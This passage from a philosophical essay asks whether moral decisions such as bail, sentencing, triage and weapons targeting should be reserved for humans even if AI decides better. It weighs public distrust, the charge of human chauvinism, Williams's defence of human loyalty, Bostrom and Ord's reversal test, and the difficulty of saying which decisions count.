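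Other findings count against it. Most people chose the machine to decide about surgery once they could see that it had a better success rate, which should not have changed their answer if they thought a mind was essential. Many of them apparently treated having a mind mainly as a sign of being good at the job. The result might be different for parole or sentencing, where there is no agreed success rate to show people, and Bigman and Gray didn't try to show one. A survey can show that people believe a computer feels nothing, but it can't show whether the belief is true or whether feeling matters to a good decision.

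The second reply can hold even if the intuition is wrong. People may have a claim to be governed by procedures they can accept, even if their reasons for rejecting the alternatives are poor. Woods quotes the legal scholar Tim Wu's suggestion that a human decision in major cases may become "a basic indicium of fairness". This has some force in a democracy, because a government that imposed machine sentencing on a public that rates it 1.85 out of 7 would be ruling people in a way they reject.

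But the studies don't show that people have rejected machine decisions after thinking them over. In the ninth study, a machine was unpopular when people judged it alone but popular when they compared it with a less successful doctor, and it isn't clear which response a government should respect. People's claim to procedures they find acceptable is more convincing when they know what they are giving up. It also matters whose acceptance counts. Bigman and Gray's participants were judging what should happen to strangers, but the person with the most at stake in a parole hearing is the prisoner, who may see things differently from a comfortable majority. And not every rejection deserves respect. Woods gives the example of a patient who is disgusted by the best doctor because of the doctor's race, and nobody thinks a hospital should arrange its staff to suit such patients.

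The third reply is that distrust can itself cause harm. Suppose a hospital sees 10,000 emergency patients a year, and letting software decide their priority would save ten lives. Suppose also that some patients stay away because they dislike the idea, and one in 20 of them dies as a result. If 1% of patients stay away, five die, and the software's benefit is halved. At 2%, the benefit is gone. The hospital would then have good reason to keep its nurses in charge, even if the distrust was unfounded.

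This is the hardest reply for critics to dismiss, because it uses their way of counting, but it lacks evidence. The experiments recorded ratings, choices in imaginary cases and intentions to buy shoes, but not whether people avoided a hospital or ignored a court because a machine had made the decision. The reply also supports only a temporary rule. If patients came to trust the software, the deaths from staying away would stop, and this reason for keeping the decision human would no longer apply. A hospital that relied on this reason should therefore be running trials of the software and publishing the results next to the nurses' own, which is also the comparison that changed most people's minds about the surgeon.

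## Is reserving decisions for humans a form of chauvinism?

A patient may believe a hospital's trial results and still want a nurse to decide simply because a nurse is human. No further evidence will change that preference, which critics call human chauvinism. Philosophers first made this charge in the 1970s, in a dispute about animals and the natural world.

In *Is there a need for a new, an environmental ethic?* (1973), Richard Routley argued that animals, and even things that feel nothing, can have value for their own sake. Western liberals commonly held that people may do as they like if they don't harm others or irreparably harm themselves. Routley called this principle "basic human chauvinism", because it puts humans first and everything else last. In the same decade, Richard Ryder and Peter Singer used the word "speciesism" for much the same fault. Singer applied it to how people weigh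 interests, as when a speciesist gives an animal's pain less weight than equal human pain because the one suffering is an animal. Fjellstrom points out that "human chauvinism" was the broader term, since it also covered favouritism in assigning value and setting limits on what people may do.

In *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism* (1979), Routley and Routley define chauvinism as treating those outside a class as substantially inferior when "there is not sufficient justification" for it. Human chauvinism is the case where the class is humanity. On this definition, a rule isn't chauvinist just because it treats people and machines differently, so a critic has to show that the reasons for the rule fail before calling it chauvinist. Hayward, in *Anthropocentrism* (1997), similarly thinks that some ways of putting humans first are unobjectionable.

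The Routleys and Singer attacked the claim that only humans count morally, or that they count for more. Reserving decisions for humans rests on a separate claim, that only humans may decide. People can accept either claim and reject the other. An animal-rights campaigner may think a pig's pain matters as much as a person's and still want human judges. A critic of human judges who cares only about people may want machines to pass sentence for those people's sake.

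The objection therefore doesn't depend on the claim that exclusion wrongs an AI. If a hospital refuses to use a scanner because a Swedish company made it, it wrongs a patient whose tumour the scanner would have found, even though it doesn't wrong the scanner.

### The argument from arbitrary exclusion

Applied to decisions, the charge runs:

1. A rule that bars a candidate from making a decision needs a reason that bears on making it well or on being entitled to make it.
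2. A machine could match human decision-makers in every respect that such reasons mention.
3. The only difference left would be that the machine isn't human.
4. Not being human is no reason in itself.
5. So a rule that still barred the machine would be arbitrary.

The first premise includes entitlement because, as Moor pointed out, ability doesn't give anyone authority. A brilliant law professor can't pass sentence in court just by being brilliant. But a government can appoint the professor as a judge, and critics ask why it could never appoint a machine.

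For the fourth premise, critics can borrow from the Routleys, who compared drawing the moral boundary around a species to running a club for blue-eyed, blond people over six feet tall. They held that any trait supposed to justify the boundary must be present in all properly functioning humans, including infants, must be absent in all nonhumans, and must explain why those who lack it may be treated as mere instruments. They considered about thirty candidates, from using tools to laughing at oneself, and rejected them all. They also asked why reasoning, even if only humans could do it, should matter more than the ability to mix concrete. Singer similarly argued that some animals also have any trait basic enough for every human to have.

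This argument loses some of its force when the subject is authority. We can say that infants aren't fit to be judges without denying that they matter morally. A trait that justifies reserving decisions for humans needs to be present only in the people we would allow to decide. By the Routleys' own scoring, being morally responsible for one's actions failed only because some humans lack that trait. It is therefore a good reason not to let animals be judges, and it would exclude machines too, unless a machine could be morally responsible.

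### An ape, an alien and a cold judge

Changing only the species can reveal whether an objection is really about species. Imagine an ape with the intelligence and conscience of a good magistrate. She grew up in the town, has a family there, and can go to prison for breaking its laws. Barring her from serving as a magistrate because she is an ape looks like plain prejudice.

Many people would hesitate to appoint a compassionate alien who had studied human law but landed only last week. If they would no longer hesitate after the alien had lived among them for twenty years, they hesitated because the alien was a stranger, not because it wasn't human.

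The last candidate is a human judge who follows the law exactly and feels nothing for anyone. Some defenders of human decisions will object to this judge as much as to a program, which suggests that they care about feeling. Others will accept the judge but reject a program that gives the same sentences and also feels nothing. They need another reason for treating the two differently, and if they can't find one, the charge of chauvinism is justified.

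Defenders commonly give four reasons that don't mention species. The candidates compare as follows.

| Candidate | Feels for others | Acts for moral reasons | Open to punishment | Lives with the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary local judge | yes | usually | yes | yes |
| Judge who feels nothing | no | doubtful | yes | yes |
| Ape who grew up in the town | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Alien who landed last week | yes | yes | perhaps | not yet |
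| Program of today's kind | probably not | doubtful | no | no |

None of the four reasons separates the humans from all the others. But the program does badly on all four, so a defender can oppose today's programs without chauvinism. The dispute is about a rule that would exclude every possible machine.

### The capacity to feel

DeVita, in *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions*, describes an emergency department after a pile-up, with more casualties than the staff can treat. The doctors keep moving between the medical facts and what they owe each patient. DeVita thinks they can do this only because living among other people has given them empathy and a practical grasp of morality, and that a program can't get these from any amount of data. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, also find it plausible that robots will lack empathy.

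Much of DeVita's argument concerns competence, so it no longer applies once we assume that AI makes better moral judgments. The remaining argument is that whoever decides should feel the seriousness of the decision, whatever they decide. DeVita ultimately attributes programs' lack of concern to their "technological, non-human nature", which comes close to chauvinism. If empathy is what matters, "non-human" adds nothing to the argument, because the ape is non-human and has empathy.

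A rule based on feeling would exclude psychopaths, people whose illness or medication has dulled their emotions, and perhaps some judges who feel less after hearing too many cases. It would also admit a machine that really felt for people, such as an emulation (a detailed copy of a human brain running on a computer), if one could feel.

Defenders can answer that being human is a convenient test for empathy. Nearly everyone feels something for other people, no court examines its judges for empathy, and nobody knows how to examine a machine for it. This is a respectable reason, and a rule based on it isn't chauvinist by the Routleys' definition. But the reason would no longer hold if somebody found a reliable test for feeling in machines. The rule also means judging each candidate by the record of a group, which is what many defenders of human judges dislike about risk scores.

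### Acting for moral reasons

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser looked for an objection to autonomous weapons that better engineering could never remove. According to Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, they argued that it would be wrong to deploy such weapons even if they made moral decisions as well as people do, because the weapons can't act for the right reasons. Simpson thinks this argument is unsound.

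Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes their main example, a sociopathic soldier. He fights on the just side and obeys the rules about whom he may kill and how much force he may use. He takes no pleasure in killing, but other people's suffering gives him no reason to hold back, and this makes him good at his job. They argue that anyone troubled by sending him to war should also be troubled by sending a machine.

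Whatever its other faults, this argument isn't chauvinist, since its main example is a man it would keep out of the army. It would also exclude a soldier who shoots only lawful targets but out of hatred, and a judge who passes fair sentences only to win re-election. It would admit any machine that could treat someone's suffering as a reason.

According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots* (2015), Purves and his colleagues doubt that a machine could make moral judgements, because a robot has to follow instructions and nobody can reduce moral judgement to a complete list of principles. The blog replies that machines can learn from sample cases without such a list, and that engineers might one day copy a brain. The first reply is stronger now, because language models learn to discuss moral questions largely from examples. This doesn't show that a model acts for moral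 reasons, since it might only have learned what people say about them.

Philosophical Disquisitions also gives a numerical example. A soldier with sound moral judgement picks the wrong target 20% of the time because he is slow and misreads the scene, while a weapon with no moral judgement does so 5% of the time. Over 1,000 targets, the soldier makes 200 mistakes and the weapon 50. It is hard to justify the additional 150 mistakes to the victims or their families by saying that the soldier had better reasons. Purves and his colleagues think the lack of right reasons counts strongly against a weapon, but that a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh it.

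Real soldiers also complicate the comparison because some of them fight for bad reasons. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill* (2022) argues that a weapon that can't act for the wrong reason is morally preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. Suppose 90 soldiers in 100 fight for good reasons and ten out of hatred. Replacing them all with machines would remove both the good motives and the hatred. Someone who thinks that killing from hatred is far worse than killing from no motive may prefer the machines, even before considering how many mistakes each side would make.

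Dombrovszki objects that driverless cars, like autonomous weapons, can't act for moral reasons and sometimes make decisions that kill. Purves and his colleagues had replied that cars exist for peaceful purposes and rarely make such decisions. Dombrovszki answers that most of a weapon's lethal decisions in a just war concern legitimate targets, so a fair comparison would count only accidental civilian deaths. He adds that traditional just war theory requires right intentions from the leaders who start a war, not from every soldier. If so, a human commander could supply the good reasons and leave the targeting to a machine.

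### Punishment and membership

Robert Sparrow has argued that nobody can meaningfully punish a weapon, so no one may end up answering for what it does. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* replies that a robot able to tell combatants from civilians will sometimes make mistakes, which gives its designers a reason to make it respond to blame. That might make the robot safer, but correcting a mistake isn't the same as being punished for it. A thermostat can correct itself, but punishment seems to require someone with something to lose.

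Requiring decision-makers to bear the consequences of their wrong decisions excludes more humans than defenders may expect. American judges generally can't be sued for their rulings, however bad, so many of them would fail this test. Even Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's requirement of role-reversibility, that a judge could be in the place of the person judged, would exclude some judges if taken strictly. In English law only a mother can commit infanticide, so a male judge who tries a woman for it could never be in her place. Role-reversibility would, however, admit a machine that could stand trial.

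Membership of a community is a more promising reason, because it doesn't depend on merit. Barring foreigners from voting in an election doesn't imply that they are less intelligent than citizens. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins apply a related idea to war in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*. They suggest that soldiers give up their right not to be killed under an implicit contract made only with other human soldiers, partly because a machine can't understand the value of a human life. We can test this by asking whether an alien soldier who understood that value could join the contract. If it could, the argument rests on understanding, and otherwise it rests only on being human.

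In courts and hospitals, the argument would be that the people who live with a decision should make it. This would exclude the foreign judges whom several small Pacific states appoint, and a doctor who treats an injured tourist and never sees the patient again. It would also exclude today's programs, which have no life in the community. But communities admit new members, and they could in principle admit a machine that lived and worked among them. If they would always refuse because the machine wasn't human, the charge of chauvinism would apply to that refusal. A community may also choose outsiders to judge it, as those Pacific states do, so its right to decide who judges doesn't show that it must choose a human.

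### Williams's "human prejudice"

Each of the four reasons tries to avoid relying on species. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that people had no need to be embarrassed about relying on it. His *The Human Prejudice* starts from the claim that there is no cosmic point of view from which humans could be important or unimportant, though they are important to us.

Williams argues that "it's a human being" works as a reason. If people are trapped in a burning building, we send help without first asking how rational they are. Racists who have to justify themselves usually make false claims about intelligence or character, but people who favour humans seldom feel they need such a pretext. Singer would replace species with traits such as self-awareness and rationality. Williams asks why those traits should matter when being human doesn't. One could answer that we value them, but we value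 humanity too. Answering that they are simply better assumes the cosmic point of view again.

Williams then imagines aliens who are benevolent, reasonable and much better than us at running peaceful societies. They have found that they need to be in charge, and they will painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate on principle, and others would resist under a banner such as "Defend humanity". Williams thinks the resisters' loyalty to their species is an ethical idea we already have. He ends by asking readers which side they are on.

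The alien case is much closer to the dispute over AI than the burning building, which is about whom we should rescue. The aliens want to make the decisions themselves, and they may well make them better than we would.

Singer answered Williams, "I'm on the side that does what is right" (quoted in Grau 2016, *A Sensible Speciesism*). He sees siding with one's species no matter what as a tribal instinct. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objects that species is only a matter of chromosomes or who can interbreed with whom, so it is as arbitrary as race. He argues that we wouldn't much care if we discovered that half the people we know were made of silicon.

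Grau defends Williams by distinguishing the biologist's concept of a human from the everyday one. Our silicon neighbours would still be human in the everyday sense, so the example doesn't show that humanity is irrelevant. This is a good reply to Savulescu, but it creates a problem for anyone who wants to exclude all machines. If silicon people can be human in the sense that matters, being made of silicon can't disqualify an AI. The reason for excluding it would have to be how it lives and what it shares with us, and a future AI might share more.

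Savulescu also suggests that self-interest could justify resisting the aliens. Grau replies that this abandons the moral question, because morality might still require surrender. The reply shows how uncomfortable it is to give up all loyalty to humans. But Grau claims only that being human can matter morally, and doesn't try to say when or how much. Someone who defends reserving decisions for humans needs to know how much it matters, because they have to weigh it against the lives that could be lost by reserving those decisions.

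### When other humans pay for the loyalty

Loyalty to humanity clearly means siding with humans in a conflict with aliens, but in a bail court the judge and the defendants are all human. If the New York simulation is roughly right, a program could let more defendants wait for trial at home without increasing missed hearings. Loyalty to humanity can't explain why the judge's authority should come before those defendants' liberty. In the burning building, it is a reason to choose the machine if the machine would get more people out.

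A comparable case is a family that insists on having an uncle operate on his niece, even though a stranger's patients die half as often as his. The family's loyalty to the uncle puts the niece, who is also family, at greater risk.

Defenders can reply that Williams's resisters are protecting self-rule rather than the jobs of a few officials. Nations have accepted poverty and worse administration to be free of efficient foreign rulers, and it would be odd to call all of them irrational. This is a serious reply because it bases loyalty on more than a preference for familiar people. But it is most convincing when the people who make the sacrifice have chosen it and share in the benefits. Anyone may need an emergency department one day, so people who vote for human triage are mostly risking their own lives. Most voters never expect to face a bail hearing, so when they vote for human judges, they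 are largely sacrificing other people's liberty for their own independence.

Williams accepted that critics of speciesism are often right about particular policies towards animals, though he thought them wrong about the idea behind it. Critics of reserving decisions for humans could likewise be right about particular policies and wrong about the underlying idea. The aliens would take over government as a whole and change what people are like, and nobody could vote them out. A bail program does neither of those things, and it applies a law the legislature can repeal. Loyalty to human self-rule is a reason for people to keep the power to appoint, instruct and dismiss machines. It is a reason to keep the decisions themselves only if delegating too many would make people lose that power. That could happen if machines ran every court, hospital and army, but one bail court is unlikely to cause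 it.

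## Would we choose human decisions if machines had been deciding first?

A community that keeps its human judges may be protecting its self-rule, or it may just be used to them. The second would be status quo bias, which psychologists have found in many ordinary choices. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a study of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Both groups chose from six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% kept it and 5.7% chose the cheaper service that the other group had. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3% kept it and 5.8% chose the reliable one.

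Part of people's aversion to machines seems to work the same way. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, told 594 Americans about a college that had tested its admissions officer or an admissions program on old applications. Whichever it tested missed 16 of 30 students who had failed to graduate. Some participants read that human officers were the convention, in use for ten years and at 85% of colleges, and others read the same about programs. They then rated how serious and worrying the mistakes were, from 1 to 6. The program's mistakes scored 5.01 and the officer's 4.23 when humans were the convention, compared with 4.91 and 4.60 when programs were.

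So the gap shrank from 0.78 to 0.31, mostly because participants became harsher towards the human, but some bias against the program remained. In *Worse Than Human?*, Bambauer and Risch (2022) found a similar pattern when they randomly gave over 4,000 Americans a human or an algorithm to decide something like a bank loan or a traffic fine, then let them switch. People tended to stay with the one they were given, but when the two were otherwise equal and their error rates were unknown, 65% chose the human. Neither study included decisions about prison, where the preference for a human may be stronger.

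### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord wanted a way to detect status quo bias in arguments about ethics. Their main example was a safe, affordable treatment that would make people more intelligent. Some critics thought it would do more harm than good, perhaps because cleverer people would be more easily bored or would invent worse weapons. Bostrom and Ord suggested asking those critics whether it would be good to make people slightly less intelligent. Nearly all would say no, so they must believe that human intelligence happens to be at a level where a little more or a little less would make things worse.

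That could be true, but it would be a coincidence. If a quantity can take a hundred values, usually only a few of them are better than the values on either side, and there is no obvious reason why the present value should be one of them. Under the reversal test, anyone who rejects a change in both directions therefore has to explain why the present level is best, or at least why moving away from it isn't worthwhile. If they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

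The test doesn't show that the present arrangement is wrong, and people can often meet the burden. Bostrom and Ord imagine making everyone four inches taller. This would bring no obvious benefit, and clothes, buildings and vehicles suit people of the present height, so it is reasonable to oppose both an increase and a decrease. The burden doesn't fall on people who would welcome a change in the opposite direction. The philosopher Michael Sandel objects to parents controlling their children's traits through genetic enhancement, but he also seems to think that parents already control their children too much, so his view may pass the test.

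### More human decisions, or fewer?

To apply the test to reserved decisions, we can take the share of a society's moral decisions that humans make as the quantity.

1. Propose lowering the share, for example by letting a program decide bail. The defender of human decisions says this would be bad.
2. Propose raising it. Doctors would rank liver patients by judgement instead of by formula, carmakers would remove automatic emergency braking, and courts would give up their scoring rules.
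3. If the defender also rejects this, they must think that the present share is better than a somewhat higher or lower one.
4. The defender then has to explain why.

The explanation is harder because the share of decisions left to humans has been falling for decades, and people have soon come to defend each new arrangement. Someone who opposed the liver formula in 2001 and would oppose removing it today has changed their mind about the best share just as practice changed. They may reasonably say that they learned from the results. But someone who wants to reserve decisions for humans "even if AI judges better" can't give that answer, because they have said that good results wouldn't be enough.

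A better answer is that braking and sentencing are such different decisions that someone can want machines to do the first and humans the second, without caring what share of all decisions machines make. That explains why they reject both changes, provided they can say how the two decisions differ.

Critics can avoid this answer by applying the test within a single kind of decision. Suppose a court estimates a defendant's risk by combining a program's estimate with a judge's:

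risk = w × program's estimate + (1 − w) × judge's estimate

Here w is the weight, from 0 to 1, given to the program's estimate, and the test was designed for quantities of this kind. If the program estimates the risk at 20% and the judge estimates it at 60%, a weight of 0.25 gives a combined estimate of 50%, and a weight of 0.75 gives 30%. Anyone who thinks 0.25 is right, and that both 0.2 and 0.3 would be worse, needs some evidence about how accurate judges and programs are.

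### Quantities and kinds

Bostrom and Ord designed the test for quantities that can rise or fall, and for claims about consequences. The choice between a judge and a machine often doesn't fit that description. A particular defendant gets one or the other, and with only two options, we don't need to explain why one of them is the present arrangement. Bostrom and Ord also say that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, and handing over every bail decision at once would be one.

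The reversal test is also hard to apply where humans already make all the decisions. If judges choose every criminal sentence in a country, the human share can't rise above 100%, so nobody can propose the opposite change. Nor is it suspicious for the best value to lie at the end of a scale. Someone who opposes all child labour doesn't have to explain why the best amount happens to be zero. The test therefore puts more pressure on people who defend a mixture of human and machine decisions than on people who defend a complete ban on machine decisions.

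For an either/or choice, we can swap the starting points instead. EA Forum's *Reversal test* gives an example based on the experience machine, a hypothetical device that would feed someone a lifetime of pleasant illusions. People are usually asked whether they would plug in, but we can also ask whether they would disconnect if they found out they had been in the machine all along. Someone who would refuse to do either seems to care about keeping the life they have, and not only about living in reality. We can likewise ask whether a country that had always had machine judges should replace them with people.

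### A country with machine bail

Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test uses a story to make such a swap. A chemical gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, but a safe gene therapy permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage, so people take it. Years later the chemical starts to disappear. If people do nothing, they will become more intelligent than they were before the accident. It would be absurd to poison the water again to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord argue that there is therefore a strong case for the therapy even if the water had never been poisoned, since the result would be the same.

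A similar story can be told about bail, with figures borrowed from the New York simulation.

1. A country's judges decide 100,000 bail cases a year and jail 26,400 people.
2. A fire destroys the criminal records. With so little to go on, judges would have to jail 35,000 people to prevent a rise in missed hearings. A program can manage with the surviving records and jail only 26,400, so the country adopts it.
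3. Twenty years later, clerks have rebuilt the archive. With full records, the program needs to jail only 15,300 people, and no more hearings are missed than before the fire.
4. Someone proposes bringing back the judges. The country would jail 11,100 more people a year.

The country could instead have kept jailing 26,400 people and used the program to reduce missed hearings. In that case, bringing back the judges would increase missed hearings by up to a third.

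Many people who would hesitate to introduce machine bail would probably also hesitate to abolish it where it was already in use. The way the numbers are expressed may contribute to this. Replacing judges with the program would cut detention by 42%, while switching back to judges would raise it by 73%. Both percentages describe the same 11,100 people, but people tend to give losses more weight than equal gains.

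If the country shouldn't go back, Bostrom and Ord's reasoning implies that a country with judges has a strong reason to adopt the program. They also think the double test already allows for transition costs and risk, because anyone who judges that the first change should stay has taken them into account. This is less convincing for bail than for drinking water. After twenty years, the country has paid for its program and knows that it works, while its former judges have retired or forgotten how to decide bail. Those reasons alone could justify keeping the program. We can remove the cost of going back by supposing that the country has kept well-trained judges who could start tomorrow. But we can't remove the program's twenty-year record, so the test supports adopting only a program with a similar record.

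A defender of human judges can also answer that the country should bring them back. This would be hard to tell the 11,100 people, but it isn't absurd in principle. If a country had long kept crime down by punishing offenders' relatives, we would tell it to stop, even if crime then rose. Someone who thinks a machine's verdict wrongs a defendant in a comparable way can say the same about machine bail, and nobody could accuse them of status quo bias. They would still have to show that the wrong is that serious.

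### Reasons to stay put

*The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (Clarke, 2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord should have been clearer about the burden of proof their test imposes, that they overlooked a way of meeting it, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they thought. One reason to use the test carefully is that people can reject both changes without being attached to the present. Clarke notes that opponents of enhancement often reason like supporters of the precautionary principle, which advises against steps that might do serious harm. Somebody with that outlook might oppose both a new bail program and the removal of an old liver formula. But a cautious person should also count the harm that present practice does, such as jailing people who would have come to court.

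**Adaptation.** Bostrom and Ord accept that evolution may have brought some quantities, such as the size of the heart relative to the body, close to their best value. Janhonen, in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, similarly suggests that our inborn preference for the status quo may contain some wisdom. This defence is weak for human courts, which had no competitors until recently. It is stronger in fields such as organ allocation, where formulas and human judgement have competed for years, but the formulas have mostly won there.

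**Transition costs.** The United States might be better off with the metric system and still be right not to switch, because switching would be expensive. A court that adopts a program has to buy and test it, rewrite its procedures and retrain its staff. It pays most of these costs only once, but the benefits continue. Suppose the change costs a country $300 million, and the country would pay $10,000 to keep one person out of jail before trial. Keeping 11,100 people out each year is then worth $111 million, so the change pays for itself in under three years. In a small court with a few hundred cases a year, the change might never pay for itself.

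Bostrom and Ord argue that uncertainty is a reason to keep the present arrangement only if the expected losses from changing it are larger than the expected gains. They imagine a tribe of Australopithecus, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could not have foreseen literature or medicine. Clarke replies that greater intelligence would probably have given the tribe longer lives, but that there is no good reason to think it would have made them happier.

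Clarke also separates the harm a successful enhancement might do from the harm of a failed attempt. The clause "even if AI judges better" excludes the second kind, but a legislature has to consider it. Suppose a new bail program will probably spare 11,100 people from jail in its first year, but might have a fault that jails 50,000 extra people before anyone notices. If the chance of the fault is one in ten, the expected result is about 5,000 fewer people in jail. If it is one in five, the expected result is about 1,100 more. A trial in one district would limit the damage and help show which estimate is right. The risk is therefore a good reason to begin with a trial, but it doesn't justify a permanent rule, which would prevent anyone from learning how large the risk is.

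People get worse at what they stop doing. *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* (Crootof 2019) cites a report that pilots became worse at interpreting unusual data and keeping track of their position after autopilots arrived. Judges who no longer decided bail would presumably get worse at it too, and a country might then be unable to return to human decisions if its program failed. Wrongly dismissing judges would therefore be harder to correct than wrongly keeping them, because a country could adopt a program the next year but may need a decade to train new judges.

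The country could reduce this danger by giving judges a random 5% of cases. At the rates in the example, about 555 more people would go to jail each year, but the country would keep some experienced judges and could go on comparing their results with the program's. This would still reserve some decisions for humans, but only a small share, and the arrangement would depend on the results.

### Lock-in

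Crootof's larger worry is that the law would stop developing. Judges build common law case by case, so it changes as they meet new situations. Judges also change as society does, and younger ones replace those who retire. Once officials have turned a rule into software, inertia and lobbying can make it as hard to change as a statute, and fewer people notice that there is anything to change. A program that learns from past decisions may also repeat past prejudices. Amazon abandoned a recruiting program that had learned to mark women down because most of the successful applicants in its data were men. Crootof thinks courts would have to set aside money to retrain their systems regularly, so that the law doesn't fall behind society.

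This is a serious drawback, but courts could manage some of it. A legislature could require a new system every few years, as the legal scholar Eugene Volokh has proposed for AI judges. Crootof also wrote before officials could change how a language model handles a case by rewriting its instructions in ordinary English. It may now be easier to update one program than to change the habits of a thousand judges. The political obstacles are harder to remove, especially if a company owns the program and profits from keeping it as it is.

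Crootof acknowledges that people sometimes want rules that are hard to change, which is why they write constitutions. But whoever writes such rules gets more say than the people who come later. A constitutional right to a human judge, for example, would bind later generations, who might have much better machines and different views about using them.

### Keeping what we have because we have it

On the replies so far, we should keep the present arrangement only if changing it would do more harm than good. In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) goes further and defends a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when we could replace them with something more valuable. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece *Finding Oneself in the Other* lists three grounds for this bias. We may have reason to keep a thing because of its relationship to particular people, because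 it is the particular valuable thing that it is, or because we shouldn't treat everything as ours to reshape.

In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) uses Cohen's view to argue that status quo bias is sometimes rational. In the Bible, God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives Job ten more. Job has good reason to wish he still had the first ones, however good the new ones are. Nebel thinks cultures and institutions can give us similar reasons. Someone who opposes both increasing and decreasing intelligence could then say that either change would damage a valuable existing way of life. A defender of human courts could say this about an eight-hundred-year-old tradition of trial before one's neighbours.

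This answers the reversal test, but it has limits. Nebel says that the reason isn't absolute and that it doesn't protect injustice. It may give a town grounds to keep a court that its people cherish, but it gives little reason to keep a crowded bail court that deals with each defendant in a few minutes. People are also existing things of value. If a patient dies under human triage whom a program would have saved, we have lost a person by keeping the practice, and Job's story is mainly about losing people.

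Cohen's view also has different implications for different countries. It favours judges where judges came first, and a program where the program came first and people have built a valued practice around it. So it can support a particular country in changing slowly, but not the general claim that moral decisions belong to humans.

### If people stop minding

In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may fade, and people may one day demand a right to machine decisions instead. Coglianese points out that many customers already like fully automated systems. For example, eBay settles some disputes between buyers and sellers automatically, and customers who have used that service are more likely to return than those who never had a dispute. The experiment on college admissions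 makes the prediction more plausible, since a few sentences about what was normal changed how people judged the same mistakes.

Even if Coglianese's prediction is right, it doesn't settle whether we should delegate. People get used to bad arrangements as well as good ones. Nebel discusses Amartya Sen's example of a dominated housewife who comes to accept her position because she can't expect anything better, and nobody thinks her acceptance justifies it. Defendants who had never seen a judge might stop wanting one for a similar reason. Critics can fairly reply that our preference for judges may also come from having known nothing else, but this only means that neither generation's preference is good evidence by itself.

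If people came to prefer machine decisions, that would still remove the objections based on public distrust. It wouldn't affect the claim that a machine's verdict wrongs a defendant, because someone can be wronged without minding. A prediction about what people will prefer in 2060 also doesn't entitle a government to overrule people now. Asking defendants who had been through both human and machine bail hearings, in a country that let them choose between the two next time, would be more informative than a prediction.

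## Can anyone state where the line should fall?

A legislature that passes a general rule reserving moral decisions for humans has to say which decisions those are, and critics doubt that anyone can. It would not have to say if each defendant could choose between a judge and a program. Someone may be sure that a judge gives a defendant something a program can't, and still be unable to explain why a prison term needs a judge when a parking fine doesn't.

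One way to find out is to apply each of the usual criteria to the same six cases. A council fines a driver for overstaying at a meter. A bank refuses a loan. A car brakes by itself to avoid a pedestrian. A court sets a prison term. A hospital withdraws life support from an unconscious patient. A warship's defences detect an incoming missile and fire without an order.

Defenders of reserved decisions usually have the prison term and the life support in mind. Few of them would disconnect automatic braking. European Security & Defence's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024) notes that militaries already accept autonomy in missile interception because people react too slowly. People disagree about the loan. In the table, "yes" means the criterion would reserve the case for a human.

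| Case | High stakes | Irreversible | Moral content | State coercion | Room for mercy | No single best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking fine | no | no | a little | yes | yes | rarely |
| Loan | sometimes | rarely | yes | no | yes | sometimes |
| Emergency braking | yes | yes | sometimes | no | no | rarely |
| Prison term | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | often |
| Life support | yes | yes | yes | not usually | no | often |
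| Missile defence | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | rarely |

Reserving high-stakes decisions for humans would mean leaving braking and missile defence to them, the two cases where hardly anyone wants to wait for a human. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, similarly rejects high stakes as a criterion because we already let software trade stocks, approve loans and drive cars. This shows that people accept such delegation, but they could be wrong to. The bigger difficulty is that the right answer matters more as the stakes rise, so if AI judges better than humans, the case for using it gets stronger too.

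The same goes for irreversibility. Nobody can give back four years in prison the way a council can refund a fine. That is a good reason to allow time for review and to use whichever decision-maker makes the fewest mistakes, which by assumption is the machine.

The definition of moral content used so far, a choice about whose interests give way, covers far too much. A bank that lends to a risky applicant puts its depositors' interests second, and a car that brakes hard for a pedestrian endangers whoever is following too closely. Even a traffic warden makes such a choice when deciding whether to let someone off.

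State coercion is a better criterion in one respect, because it rests on legitimacy, which has nothing to do with accuracy. But it covers every parking ticket and speed-camera fine, and it leaves out a private hospital's decision to end a patient's treatment.

Mercy, in the sense of sparing someone a penalty they have earned, fits the prison term well. It also fits the driver who overstayed at the meter because a passenger had a heart attack. It doesn't fit the decision about life support, since the patient has done nothing that calls for leniency.

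Defenders could combine columns and reserve any decision that has grave consequences for an identifiable person and leaves time to think. This rule covers the prison term and the life support but excludes the fine, which isn't grave, and braking and missile defence, which allow no time to think. Each condition has a reason. Human attention is scarce, so it makes sense to keep it for grave matters. An identifiable person is someone to whom the decision-maker can answer. And a human who has no time to think can't give that person any attention.

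Critics will say that this rule fits the six cases because its author built it to fit them, and that the fair test is a case the author didn't have in mind. Emergency triage is one. The consequences may be grave, the patient is in front of the nurse, and the nurse has a few minutes to decide. The rule would reserve triage for nurses, even if software missed fewer critical illnesses. A defender could accept that result or say that a few minutes isn't enough time to think. But adjusting the rule after each unwelcome result is roughly what critics mean by drawing the line arbitrarily.

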